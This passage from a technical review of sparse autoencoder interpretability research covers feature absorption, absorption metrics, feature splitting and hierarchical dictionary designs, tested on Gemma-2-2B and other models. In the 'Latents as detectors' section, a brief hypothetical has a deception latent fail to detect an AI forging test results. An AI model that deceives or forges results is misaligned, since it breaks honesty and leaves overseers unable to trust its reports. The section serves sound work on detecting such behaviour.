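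To check whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the difference between the correct letter's logit and the average logit of the other 25 letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent changed it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 in a logit difference divides the odds by about 400.

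Latent 1085 also represents the word "short" itself, so the effect might not come from absorption: the model might be working out the letter from the word. The researchers therefore removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared, so for "short" the model depends on the S component inside this latent.

### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric, the absorption rate, which they compute for each letter as follows:

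1. They find the main latents for the letter. Usually there is one, but sometimes a feature splits, for example into separate latents for "L" and "l". They add another latent if it raises the F1 score of a probe on the chosen latents by more than 0.03.
2. They collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent, and sample 200 if there are more.
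3. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of setting each latent to zero.
4. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. For example, if the probe classifies 1,000 words correctly and 60 of them are absorbed, the rate is 6%.

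The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. They report that an F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 or an effect threshold between 0.5 and 3 would work as well. The cosine threshold is a weak filter on its own, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. Most absorbing latents had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15. The comparison of effects is the main filter against unrelated latents.

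In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher for SAEs with more latents and for SAEs with fewer active latents. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chanin and colleagues noted that absorption affected even latents that caught most of the relevant words.

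The 2024 version covered only one model and one type of SAE. For the revision, the researchers trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty for both models and, for Llama, also trained SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, including these.

### Why the metric stops at layer 17 and undercounts

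The metric relies on a latent's effect on the model's answer, so it doesn't work in later layers. The model answers at the last position of the prompt, a few tokens after the word. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention (the part of the network that moves information between positions) copies the word's first letter to that position. After this, changing the activation at the word barely affects the answer, whichever latent carries the letter. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured only layers 0 to 17. They expect absorption to continue in later layers, but the metric can't confirm it.

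The metric also probably undercounts absorption in the layers it covers. It misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive. It also misses cases where two or more latents share the letter's direction, because it requires a single latent with a dominant effect.

The metric could also overcount. For "short", the researchers repeated the test after removing the probe's direction, but the metric omits this step, so some of the counted words might be cases in which the model infers the letter from the word's identity.

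Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, adapted the metric to work at every layer and to include partial and shared absorption. Chanin and colleagues describe how such a version can avoid interventions. It calculates the share of the probe's direction that a latent contributes:

$$\frac{(\text{strength of latent} \times \text{its decoder direction})^\top d}{a^\top d}$$

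where $d$ is the probe's direction and $a$ the activation. This is faster and applies to any layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed component.

Scores on the adapted metric run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a score of 0.205 for an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 64 active latents, and 0.210 after fine-tuning the model to work better with the SAE. It is unclear whether such a small difference is meaningful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the smallest reliable difference between two runs ranged from 0.004 to 0.086 on other *SAEBench* tests. He left out the absorption test because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

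*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the absorption test to families of concepts as well as to letters in GPT-2. The paper counts absorption as full only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" differently, to mean family collapse, in which one shared parent direction replaces several active siblings.

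### When the SAE learns no clear features

An SAE can show absorption only if its latents resemble features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found conditions under which they don't. The experiment followed a design from MAIS, a research agenda by Lionel Levine. MAIS includes a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has one direction for the parent and one for the parent and child combined.

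Plascencia used 256 random directions in a 64-dimensional space, with about eight features active at once when none were nested. He varied three things:

- the share of 128 feature pairs in which one feature could be active only with the other, from 0 to 100% in eleven steps
- the sparsity penalty, from 0.0001 to 0.01 in five steps
- the number of latents, which was 128, 256 or 512

This gives 165 combinations. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs for each, or 3,300 in total, with the standard method of small random batches. He also trained 200 SAEs on ten of the combinations using all the data at every step, as MAIS specifies.

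An SAE recovered the features if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to it. It showed a merge, or clean absorption, if some latent's direction was nearly a weighted sum of two features and had a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with each. The child latent in Chanin and colleagues' toy model would count as a merge, because its cosine similarity with both features is 0.71.

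Neither clean absorption nor full recovery occurred in any of the 200 SAEs or any of the 3,300, though full recovery was impossible for the 1,100 SAEs with only 128 latents. In the 200 SAEs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a feature and its most similar latent averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. The share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Doubling the training length for one combination of settings changed almost nothing.

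These results don't contradict the toy experiment, because the conditions were very different. Chanin and colleagues used four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, with an average of 0.4 active at a time. In Plascencia's data, many more features overlapped, and the SAEs failed even when no features were nested, so hierarchy can't be the cause of the diffuse phase. The zeros limit what one can conclude from the proofs, since training doesn't necessarily reach the dictionary that minimises the loss.

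At least for spelling, Gemma Scope seems closer to the toy model than to a diffuse dictionary. For each letter, one or a few latents were much more similar to the probe than the rest.

Plascencia lists several limits of the experiment. All the SAEs were trained on the same random set of directions, and they used the basic L1 design without common additions such as restarting latents that never fire. Nesting a feature also reduced its frequency from 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,024, so the small effect of nesting is hard to interpret. Despite these limits, an SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly without finding the features that generated them, so low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary is correct.

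### Latents as detectors

Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent to detect something important. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that appears to track deceptive behaviour in a model but doesn't activate in many cases of deception. The missed cases are the ones for which the SAE has a more specific latent.

Suppose a deception latent fires on 95% of deceptive outputs, and the 5% it misses are all forged test results. The latent is then useless for detecting forged test results. Raising its sensitivity may not help, because under full absorption the latent is completely inactive on these outputs, not just weakly active.

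Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. These texts can show that it fires on the right things, but not what it misses. For latent 6510, they would all contain words that start with S, with no sign that "short" is an exception.

Editing a model through its latents is also less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B named by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since switching off the S latent can't remove an S that the "short" latent supplies. Explaining a model's behaviour with a few latents is unreliable for the same reason, because many specific latents may each carry part of a general feature.

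In the toy model, the parent latent's encoder had a negative component along the child's direction, which switched the latent off when the child feature was present, while its decoder had no such component. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between encoder and decoder could help detect absorption or even recover the hierarchy among features, but they note that it can have other causes.

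A more direct check is to measure how often the latent fires on each known subtype, rather than on all positive cases together. This requires labelled examples of each subtype, so it can't cover subtypes that nobody has thought of yet. Where such labels exist, a linear probe may be a better detector than the latent, as it was in the first-letter test.

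## Families of features inside trained dictionaries

Absorption makes a general latent miss some of its cases, but a dictionary could still contain recognisable families, with one latent for a general concept and others for its subtypes. Researchers have looked for these families by comparing SAEs of different sizes and by checking which latents fire together.

### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on text in base64, a format that writes computer files as strings of characters. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. The researchers called this feature splitting.

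Of the three base64 latents, one fired mainly on letters, one on digits and one on strings that decode to readable text. The letter and digit latents made nearly the same next tokens more likely. The main difference was that the digit latent favoured further digits much less, probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token. Latents with similar roles also had similar decoder directions. The similar effects on next tokens and the similar decoder directions both fit a geometry in which sibling latents share a parent component and differ in a smaller one.

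Bricken and colleagues used masked cosine similarity to link latents across SAEs of different sizes. They calculated the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on only the tokens where the first fired, then on only the tokens where the second fired, and took the higher value. They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4. The links didn't form a tree, because latents could merge as well as split from one SAE to the next size up. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise.

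### Latents that decompose further

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubted that any dictionary size would yield a canonical set of features. They inserted latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. In GPT-2 small, latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had missed information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but an SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar.

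Other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of them. Training for sparsity favours such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two must fire each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to fire.

The researchers then trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 small SAE and 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given only descriptions of the meta-latents picked the right latent from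 five options 73% of the time.

The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so large SAEs seem to contain combinations of what smaller SAEs represent separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task, but they leave open whether a correct set exists. The meta-latents may not be indivisible either, since the meta-SAE's training also favors combining features. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty on decomposable latents during training and reports that the resulting latents are more atomic.

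The Einstein latent also fits poorly into a tree, because it falls under scientists, famous people and Germans at once.

### When one parent latent is cheaper than several children

A dictionary can also lose the specific concepts and keep only the general one. This family collapse is distinct from absorption in the original sense. Zhang and colleagues calculate in *HiPACE* when it reduces the SAE's loss.

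In their model of a family, the parent is a direction $v$ of length 1. Each child $i$ adds its own residual direction $r_i$, also of length 1, scaled by a number $\alpha$:

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

The residuals are orthogonal to one another and to the parent. Hierarchical orthogonality is therefore an assumption of the model, and its success can't count as evidence for it. When $k$ children are active, the activation is the sum of their vectors:

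$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i$$

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ exactly and pays $\lambda k$. An SAE with only a parent latent fires it at strength $k$ and pays $\lambda$ once, but it loses all the residuals, whose squared length is $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda < \lambda k$, or

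$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three active children, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. It falls towards 0.25 as more children are active together. With only one active child there is no threshold, because the parent latent saves nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also considered dictionaries that combine a parent latent with some residual latents, and showed that these never do better than both of the other options. But an SAE with child latents can also activate only some of them, more strongly. The table shows the loss for $\alpha = 0.5$ and three active children, including the case where two child latents fire at strength 1.44.

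| Latents that fire | Error | Cost at λ = 0.3 | Cost at λ = 0.375 | Cost at λ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three children | 0 | 0.90 | 1.125 | 1.35 |
| Two children | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| Parent only | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.125 | 1.20 |

The theorem's formula gives the point where two particular strategies have equal loss, which is only roughly where collapse becomes optimal. At that threshold, firing two child latents gives a slightly lower loss than either strategy, and firing the parent gives the lowest loss only above about 0.39. With two active children, a single child latent always leaves a smaller error than a parent latent, so collapse never gives the lowest loss.

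The researchers checked the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. For each combination they drew 20,000 activations, calculated the loss of both strategies and recorded the penalty at which the parent latent had the lower loss on half of the activations with two or more active children. Applied to the most common number of active children, the formula matched this penalty to within 5.3% in all 30 cases. This confirms the arithmetic but involves no training. When they trained SAEs on 16 combinations, the switch appeared at about the predicted sparsity in 12. The four exceptions were all families of 16 children, where the SAE kept a parent latent alongside residual latents.

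### The test on WordNet families

To test the theory on a real model, Zhang and colleagues used public SAEs for Pythia-160m, each with about 32,000 latents. A family consisted of a WordNet noun and its single-token children. For each family, they derived a parent direction and child directions from the model's activations and measured how well the SAE's decoder directions matched them. The gap is the parent's score minus the children's average score. The theory predicts that families with lower thresholds collapse more easily and have larger gaps.

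The exact measure was chosen on 50 discovery families, then applied unchanged to held-out families. The correlations control for family size.

| Layer | Parent direction | Discovery families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | mean of the family's activations | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11 | main axis of variation within the family | −0.933 | −0.914 |

A control test replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of the 500 random versions matched the real correlations on the held-out families (p = 0.002). However, the result depends on the measure. With the family mean at layer 11, the correlation was not significantly stronger than with random groupings (p = 0.108). The signal was also weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

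The held-out test guards against a measure that fits only the discovery families. It doesn't show that the SAE causes the pattern, because the threshold and the gap both depend on the same model's activations. The threshold is also a proxy, since the estimate uses the total number of children in the family, while the theory concerns the number active at once. When a prompt mentions only apples, one child is active and the theory predicts no collapse.

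The researchers had preregistered a simpler test than the one in the table. They gave the SAE prompts about each child and recorded the latent that fired most strongly on each prompt. They predicted that the share of prompts with the family's most common top latent would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold. The correlation was +0.41, and a replication on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.49. The researchers traced this to family size, since any one latent accounts for a larger share of prompts by chance in a small family, and small families also have higher thresholds. After they corrected for chance, the correlation was close to zero. They describe the planned test as falsified. The positive result therefore concerns the directions in the dictionary, not which latents fire, and it comes from one small model.

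They also added the family directions to the activations at layer 6. Adding the parent direction raised the logit of the correct parent category relative to the others by a median of 0.052, which increases the odds by about 5%. Reversing the direction lowered the logit by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. Adding a child direction also raised the parent category's relative logit by 0.052. That is plausible if every child vector contains the parent direction, but it means the experiment doesn't distinguish parent directions from child directions.

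### Co-activation as a sign of hierarchy

WordNet supplies the families in advance. To find families without labels, researchers usually look for pairs in which the general latent fires whenever the specific one does. They calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both latents fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which the child latent fires}}$$

and accept a pair if the coverage exceeds a threshold. As with nested word lists, one set can lie inside another without any relation in meaning.

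A latent that fires on most tokens covers almost any other latent, even an unrelated one. Weak firing also causes errors, because coverage counts any activation above zero. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words counted as its child. The paper proposes a second condition, that the decoder directions of both latents match the direction of the child concept, which it estimates with a linear probe.

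Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured how common such errors are. They compared about 270,000 latents from 36 SAEs for a Gemma model and looked for pairs in which the tokens that activated one latent (the child) fell within those that activated another (the parent). For a sample of these pairs, they wrote a rule describing each latent and tested the rules on new tokens. They counted a pair as a real hierarchy if the parent's rule accepted the child's tokens and the child's rule rejected the parent's other tokens.

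| Share of tokens on which the parent fires | Pairs tested | Real hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

Some of the nesting reflected meaning, such as latents for Reuters and CNN under a latent for news media. But 87% of the child latents had a parent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, so most of the nesting had nothing to do with meaning. When the researchers replaced the parent with another latent of the same size, no pair passed the test for nesting.

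Coverage also misses real families, because the more complete the absorption, the less the two latents look like a parent and child. The same study matched lists of words, such as weekdays and months, to the smallest latent that covered each list. In 60% of cases, the latent for a list did not lie inside the latent for its broader group, such as time, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group.

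Results for image models are similar. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) built hierarchies from co-activation in SAEs for three image encoders. In an ordinary SAE for the encoder CLIP, about a third of the latents belonged to a hierarchy, and most hierarchies had only two levels. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But when a parent fired, its children often did not, and their activation strengths were only weakly related. Some groups contained latents that only happened to fire together.

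Even a coherent group may not match a human taxonomy. In one SAE designed to learn hierarchies, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These different pictures were probably grouped by a shared word because CLIP learned from images paired with captions.

### Angles between decoder directions

If a child's concept vector contains its parent's, as Park and colleagues propose, the two should point in similar directions. In the *HiPACE* model with $\alpha = 0.5$, the cosine is 0.89 between parent and child and 0.8 between siblings. Decoder directions should show this alignment only if each child latent represents the whole child concept. If the parent latent also fires, the child latent only has to supply the difference between the child and parent vectors, which is orthogonal to the parent vector under hierarchical orthogonality.

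In an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues collected the pairs of latents in which the parent fired on every token where the child did. The absolute cosine between the parent and child decoder directions was 0.060. Unrelated directions in this model's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so the pairs were almost orthogonal. This would be expected if the child latents held only the differences from the parent, but also if most pairs were false positives, and the paper's own examples show that this criterion produces many of those. The base64 latents have similar directions, which suggests the other arrangement, in which the parent latent has disappeared and each child carries the shared part itself.

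No study appears to have tested hierarchical orthogonality on decoder directions. The usual formula doesn't apply because SAEs normally fix every decoder direction at length 1. The dot product of the child-minus-parent difference with the parent is then the cosine between the two directions minus 1, which is zero only if the directions are identical. A test would have to give each latent a length, such as its average strength when it fires, and establish whether the child latent represents the whole concept or only its difference from the parent. It would also need pairs of latents with evidence other than co-activation that one is the parent of the other.

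## Dictionaries designed to represent hierarchy

Researchers using an ordinary SAE have to look for parent and child features after training. Several groups have instead built a hierarchy into the dictionary, which indirectly tests the geometry. If an activation for "dog" consists of an animal vector plus smaller components for mammal and dog, a dictionary with that form should describe it better than a flat one. The comparison is fair only if both dictionaries have the same number of parameters and active latents, because more of either can improve reconstruction regardless of form.

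### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged the latents of one SAE like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 the next, and so on up to all 65,536. Each of the five dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, and the loss adds up their errors:

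$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. An extra term, left out here, revives latents that never fire.

The toy experiment on absorption shows why this should help. Its parent feature appeared alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room only for the parent latent. If that latent fires whenever the parent is present, it misses the child's component on 5% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it doesn't fire when the child is present, it misses both components on those inputs, and the error is 0.10. The full dictionary can avoid this extra error because it has a child latent that can supply both components.

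Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. They compared them with six flat designs from *SAEBench*, trained on the same data in the same order. The table gives the scores for SAEs with an average of 40 active latents. The flat baseline here is BatchTopK, which, like the Matryoshka SAE, keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs.

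| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The 0.44 difference in absorption is far larger than the run-to-run noise that Chanin found on other *SAEBench* tests. The Matryoshka SAEs also isolated concepts better. In one test of this, researchers train a classifier on data in which, for example, every nurse is a woman. They then switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier can still recognise the profession.

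Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. On small models trained only on chess or Othello, they had no clear advantage, and they did somewhat worse than the other designs when 150 or more latents were active.

Varying the number of nested levels gives good evidence that the nested loss causes the improvement. With three levels instead of five, the SAE behaved more like a flat one, with better reconstruction and more absorption. With ten levels, absorption fell a little further, but replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions much more.

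However, this loss has no term for the angles between features. It should protect any general feature that is active whenever a more specific one is, such as "starts with S" when "short" is active, which is the kind of pair the absorption test uses. The result shows that modelling set inclusion helps, which is a weaker claim than hierarchical orthogonality.

### Blended parents in narrow dictionaries

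The smallest dictionaries can mix a child's direction into its parent's latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features that had the same frequencies as in the example above. The latent's encoder and decoder both combined the parent's direction with a component of the child's direction about a quarter as large.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. If a latent uses one unit direction for both reading and writing, the direction with the lowest average squared error is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

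$$\mathbb{E}[a a^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the first axis is the parent and the second the child. This eigenvector is (0.97, 0.23), so the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. The tilted latent reports some of the child when the parent appears alone and too little of it when both appear. Its average error is 0.038, compared with 0.05 for the pure parent direction.

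The researchers call this feature hedging. Unlike absorption, it comes from the reconstruction loss. In a hierarchy, a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging, because the child never appears without the parent, so the tilted latent fires no more often than an untilted one would. When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

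Hedging directly affects the angles. In the toy data, the parent direction is orthogonal to the child-minus-parent difference, but the learned parent direction has a cosine of 0.23 with that difference. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are therefore poorly suited to testing hierarchical orthogonality.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly learned features, their decoder directions should lose those parts. They measured how much the old directions changed within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the change within a random space of the same dimension. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tested. The smallest level in Bussmann and colleagues'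 main experiment has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was strong.

In one plausible example of hierarchy, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to fire on style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder, and hedging adds it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave each level's loss its own weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner-level weight of 0.25 recovered the true features almost exactly. Absorption appeared when that weight was zero, and hedging when it was too large.

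They then trained five-level SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 10 runs per setting. When each level had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, the SAEs did better on feature splitting and on detecting concepts with single latents than a flat SAE or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE, and absorption remained low. But scores on the test with the nurses were better with more weight on the inner levels, and the researchers could not explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had also found that reducing the weight of the inner levels lowered scores on this test. Chanin and colleagues show that one weight per level can't always balance every family of features, and suggest learning a weight for each latent.

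Nesting also doesn't ensure that training always produces the same dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, may not learn the same useful features.

### A small dictionary for each parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by Muchane, Richardson, Park and Veitch, takes its design directly from the polytope theory, which Park and Veitch also worked on. The architecture represents corgi as the dog vector plus a component that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

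The top level is an ordinary SAE in which 32 latents fire on each activation. Each top-level latent has a small SAE of its own, which is used only when that latent fires. The small SAE maps the activation into a subspace of four or eight dimensions, chooses one of 16 or 64 sublatents there, and maps the result back. Choosing one sublatent corresponds to choosing one corner of the category's polytope. The reconstruction is

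$$\hat a = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\, s_j(V_j a) \right)$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and direction of top-level latent $j$, $V_j$ maps into its subspace, $s_j$ is the small SAE and $U_j$ maps back.

The loss has four parts:

- the squared error of the full reconstruction
- 0.1 times the squared error of the top level alone, so that the top-level latents mean something by themselves
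- a penalty that pushes each top-level encoder direction to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the other top-level latents
- a small L1 penalty

None of these terms makes a latent's subspace orthogonal to the latent's own direction, so the experiment doesn't test hierarchical orthogonality. It tests whether a parent vector plus a choice within a small subspace describes the activations well.

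Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected while the model read Wikipedia articles in many languages. They compared it with a flat SAE that also kept 32 latents active. At the same number of top-level latents, the hierarchical SAE explained more variance, and its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less. One version with 64 sublatents per parent matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation.

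Absorption was lower and grew more slowly with dictionary size. The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the flat SAE. The gap was similar for the other five language pairs, so the latents depended somewhat less on the language of the text than the flat SAE's did.

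The hierarchical SAE has much more capacity than the baseline, though. It uses up to 64 active units (32 parents and 32 sublatents), while the baseline uses 32. It also has about five times as many parameters. Activations in this model have 2,304 entries, so an ordinary latent has 4,608 weights for its encoder and decoder directions. With a four-dimensional subspace and 16 sublatents, each parent has about 18,600 more. Computation increases much less, because only 32 of the small SAEs run on each input.

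We should therefore expect better reconstruction whether or not the model contains a hierarchy. Lower absorption could partly have the same cause, because in the Gemma Scope SAEs absorption was rarer when more latents were active. A flat SAE with 64 active latents would be a better baseline, and a Switch SAE would be even closer. This earlier design sends each activation to some of many small dictionaries but has no parent latents. In the paper's ablations, the researchers instead removed the penalty terms or the whitening, and judged the results by looking at example words.

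The examples are mixed. One top-level latent fires on marriage and has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage. Another fires on airports, but its sublatents include one for the word "airport" and one for airport size, which are not kinds of airport. When the researchers trained a dictionary of this design on Gemma's unembedding vectors, most sublatents barely fired. For "Queen", a top-level latent for "king" had a strength of 0.53, while its sublatent's strength was below 0.001.

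### A tree at equal sparsity

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. Its latents form two or four levels, and each latent below the top level can have one parent in a higher level. A child's activation is set to zero unless its parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the top level alone, the top two levels together, and so on. The main difference between the two designs is therefore the gate between parent and child.

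A fixed tree would leave many children under parents that rarely fire. During training, the procedure therefore moves inactive children to parents with large accumulated errors. Halfway through, it takes the children that are still inactive out of the tree so they can fire freely.

Cao and colleagues trained Tree, Matryoshka and flat SAEs, each with about 24,600 latents, on layer 5 activations from GPT-2 small, using 500 million tokens of the Pile. They also matched the number of active latents at each level of the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs. With 32 active latents split across two levels, for example, the Matryoshka SAE averaged 26.1 and 5.9, and the Tree SAE used 26 and 6.

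The results separate the effects of the nested loss and the gate:

- Absorption and feature splitting were about the same in Tree and Matryoshka SAEs, and much better in both than in the flat SAE. The gate adds little here, although Tree SAEs did better at the smallest dictionary size.
- Reconstruction was better in the Tree SAE than in either of the others. Extra latents can't explain this, because the numbers were matched.
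- Decoder directions overlapped slightly more in the Tree SAE than in the Matryoshka SAE, but far less than in the flat one.

The better reconstruction is the best evidence from these designs that a parent-child structure describes activations efficiently. A control in which the gates follow an arbitrary tree would strengthen that evidence. The researchers trained a version without reassignment, but compared only the share of latents that never fired, which reached 8% on one level.

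They also counted the pairs in which the parent's and child's decoder directions were both among the five closest to a probe for the child concept. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. The test is partly circular because the training objective favours such pairs, which the researchers show for a simplified case with one parent and one child. Some pairs in the trained trees still fail the test.

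The average absolute cosine between parent and child decoder directions was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in the flat one. These near-right angles are consistent with representing a child concept as its parent's vector plus an orthogonal difference, but the loss itself produces such angles. Once the parent latent has explained as much as it can, the remaining error has little component along the parent's direction, and the child latent learns to fit that error.

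### Extracting features in sequence

Matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, picks the dictionary direction with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts the activation's component along that direction, and repeats on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is exactly orthogonal to the direction just chosen. *From Flat to Hierarchical*, by Costa, Fel and colleagues, uses matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE and trains the dictionary with that encoder.

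One test compared flat, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Flat SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it but gave siblings negative cosine similarities that were not in the data, possibly because of hedging. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities between siblings as long as siblings overlapped only moderately. With strong overlap it lost both, and eventually it kept the levels separate but distorted the siblings.

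Costa and colleagues then trained SAEs on four image encoders' representations of ImageNet pictures. The matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than flat designs with the same number of active latents. Its reconstructions also kept improving when they allowed more active latents than in training, while SAEs trained with a fixed number could get worse. But these tests don't show that the gains come from representing hierarchy, because matching pursuit recomputes the remainder after every choice, which makes it a more powerful encoder than a single matrix multiplication for flat data too.

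Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small supports this reading. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction of all the designs, but it had more absorption and splitting than the flat SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret.

For example, suppose animal is (2, 0), mammal is (2, 1), and the dictionary contains the directions of animal, mammal, and mammal minus animal. For the activation (2, 1), the dot product is 2 with the animal direction and 2.24 with the mammal direction. Matching pursuit picks mammal, which leaves no remainder, so the animal latent stays inactive. The method finds the parent first only if the dictionary has no direction for the whole child, and nothing in the procedure prevents training from learning one. Costa and colleagues present the design as a tool for studying a particular kind of structure and don't claim that it is better in general.

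### Searching down a known hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) build a dictionary from a known hierarchy instead of learning it. They represent each class by the average CLIP embedding of its images, and each broader concept by the average of its children. The dictionary contains the difference between each node and its parent, so a class's embedding is the sum of the differences along its path down the hierarchy. For example, the embedding of polar bear is the embedding of bear plus the difference between the two.

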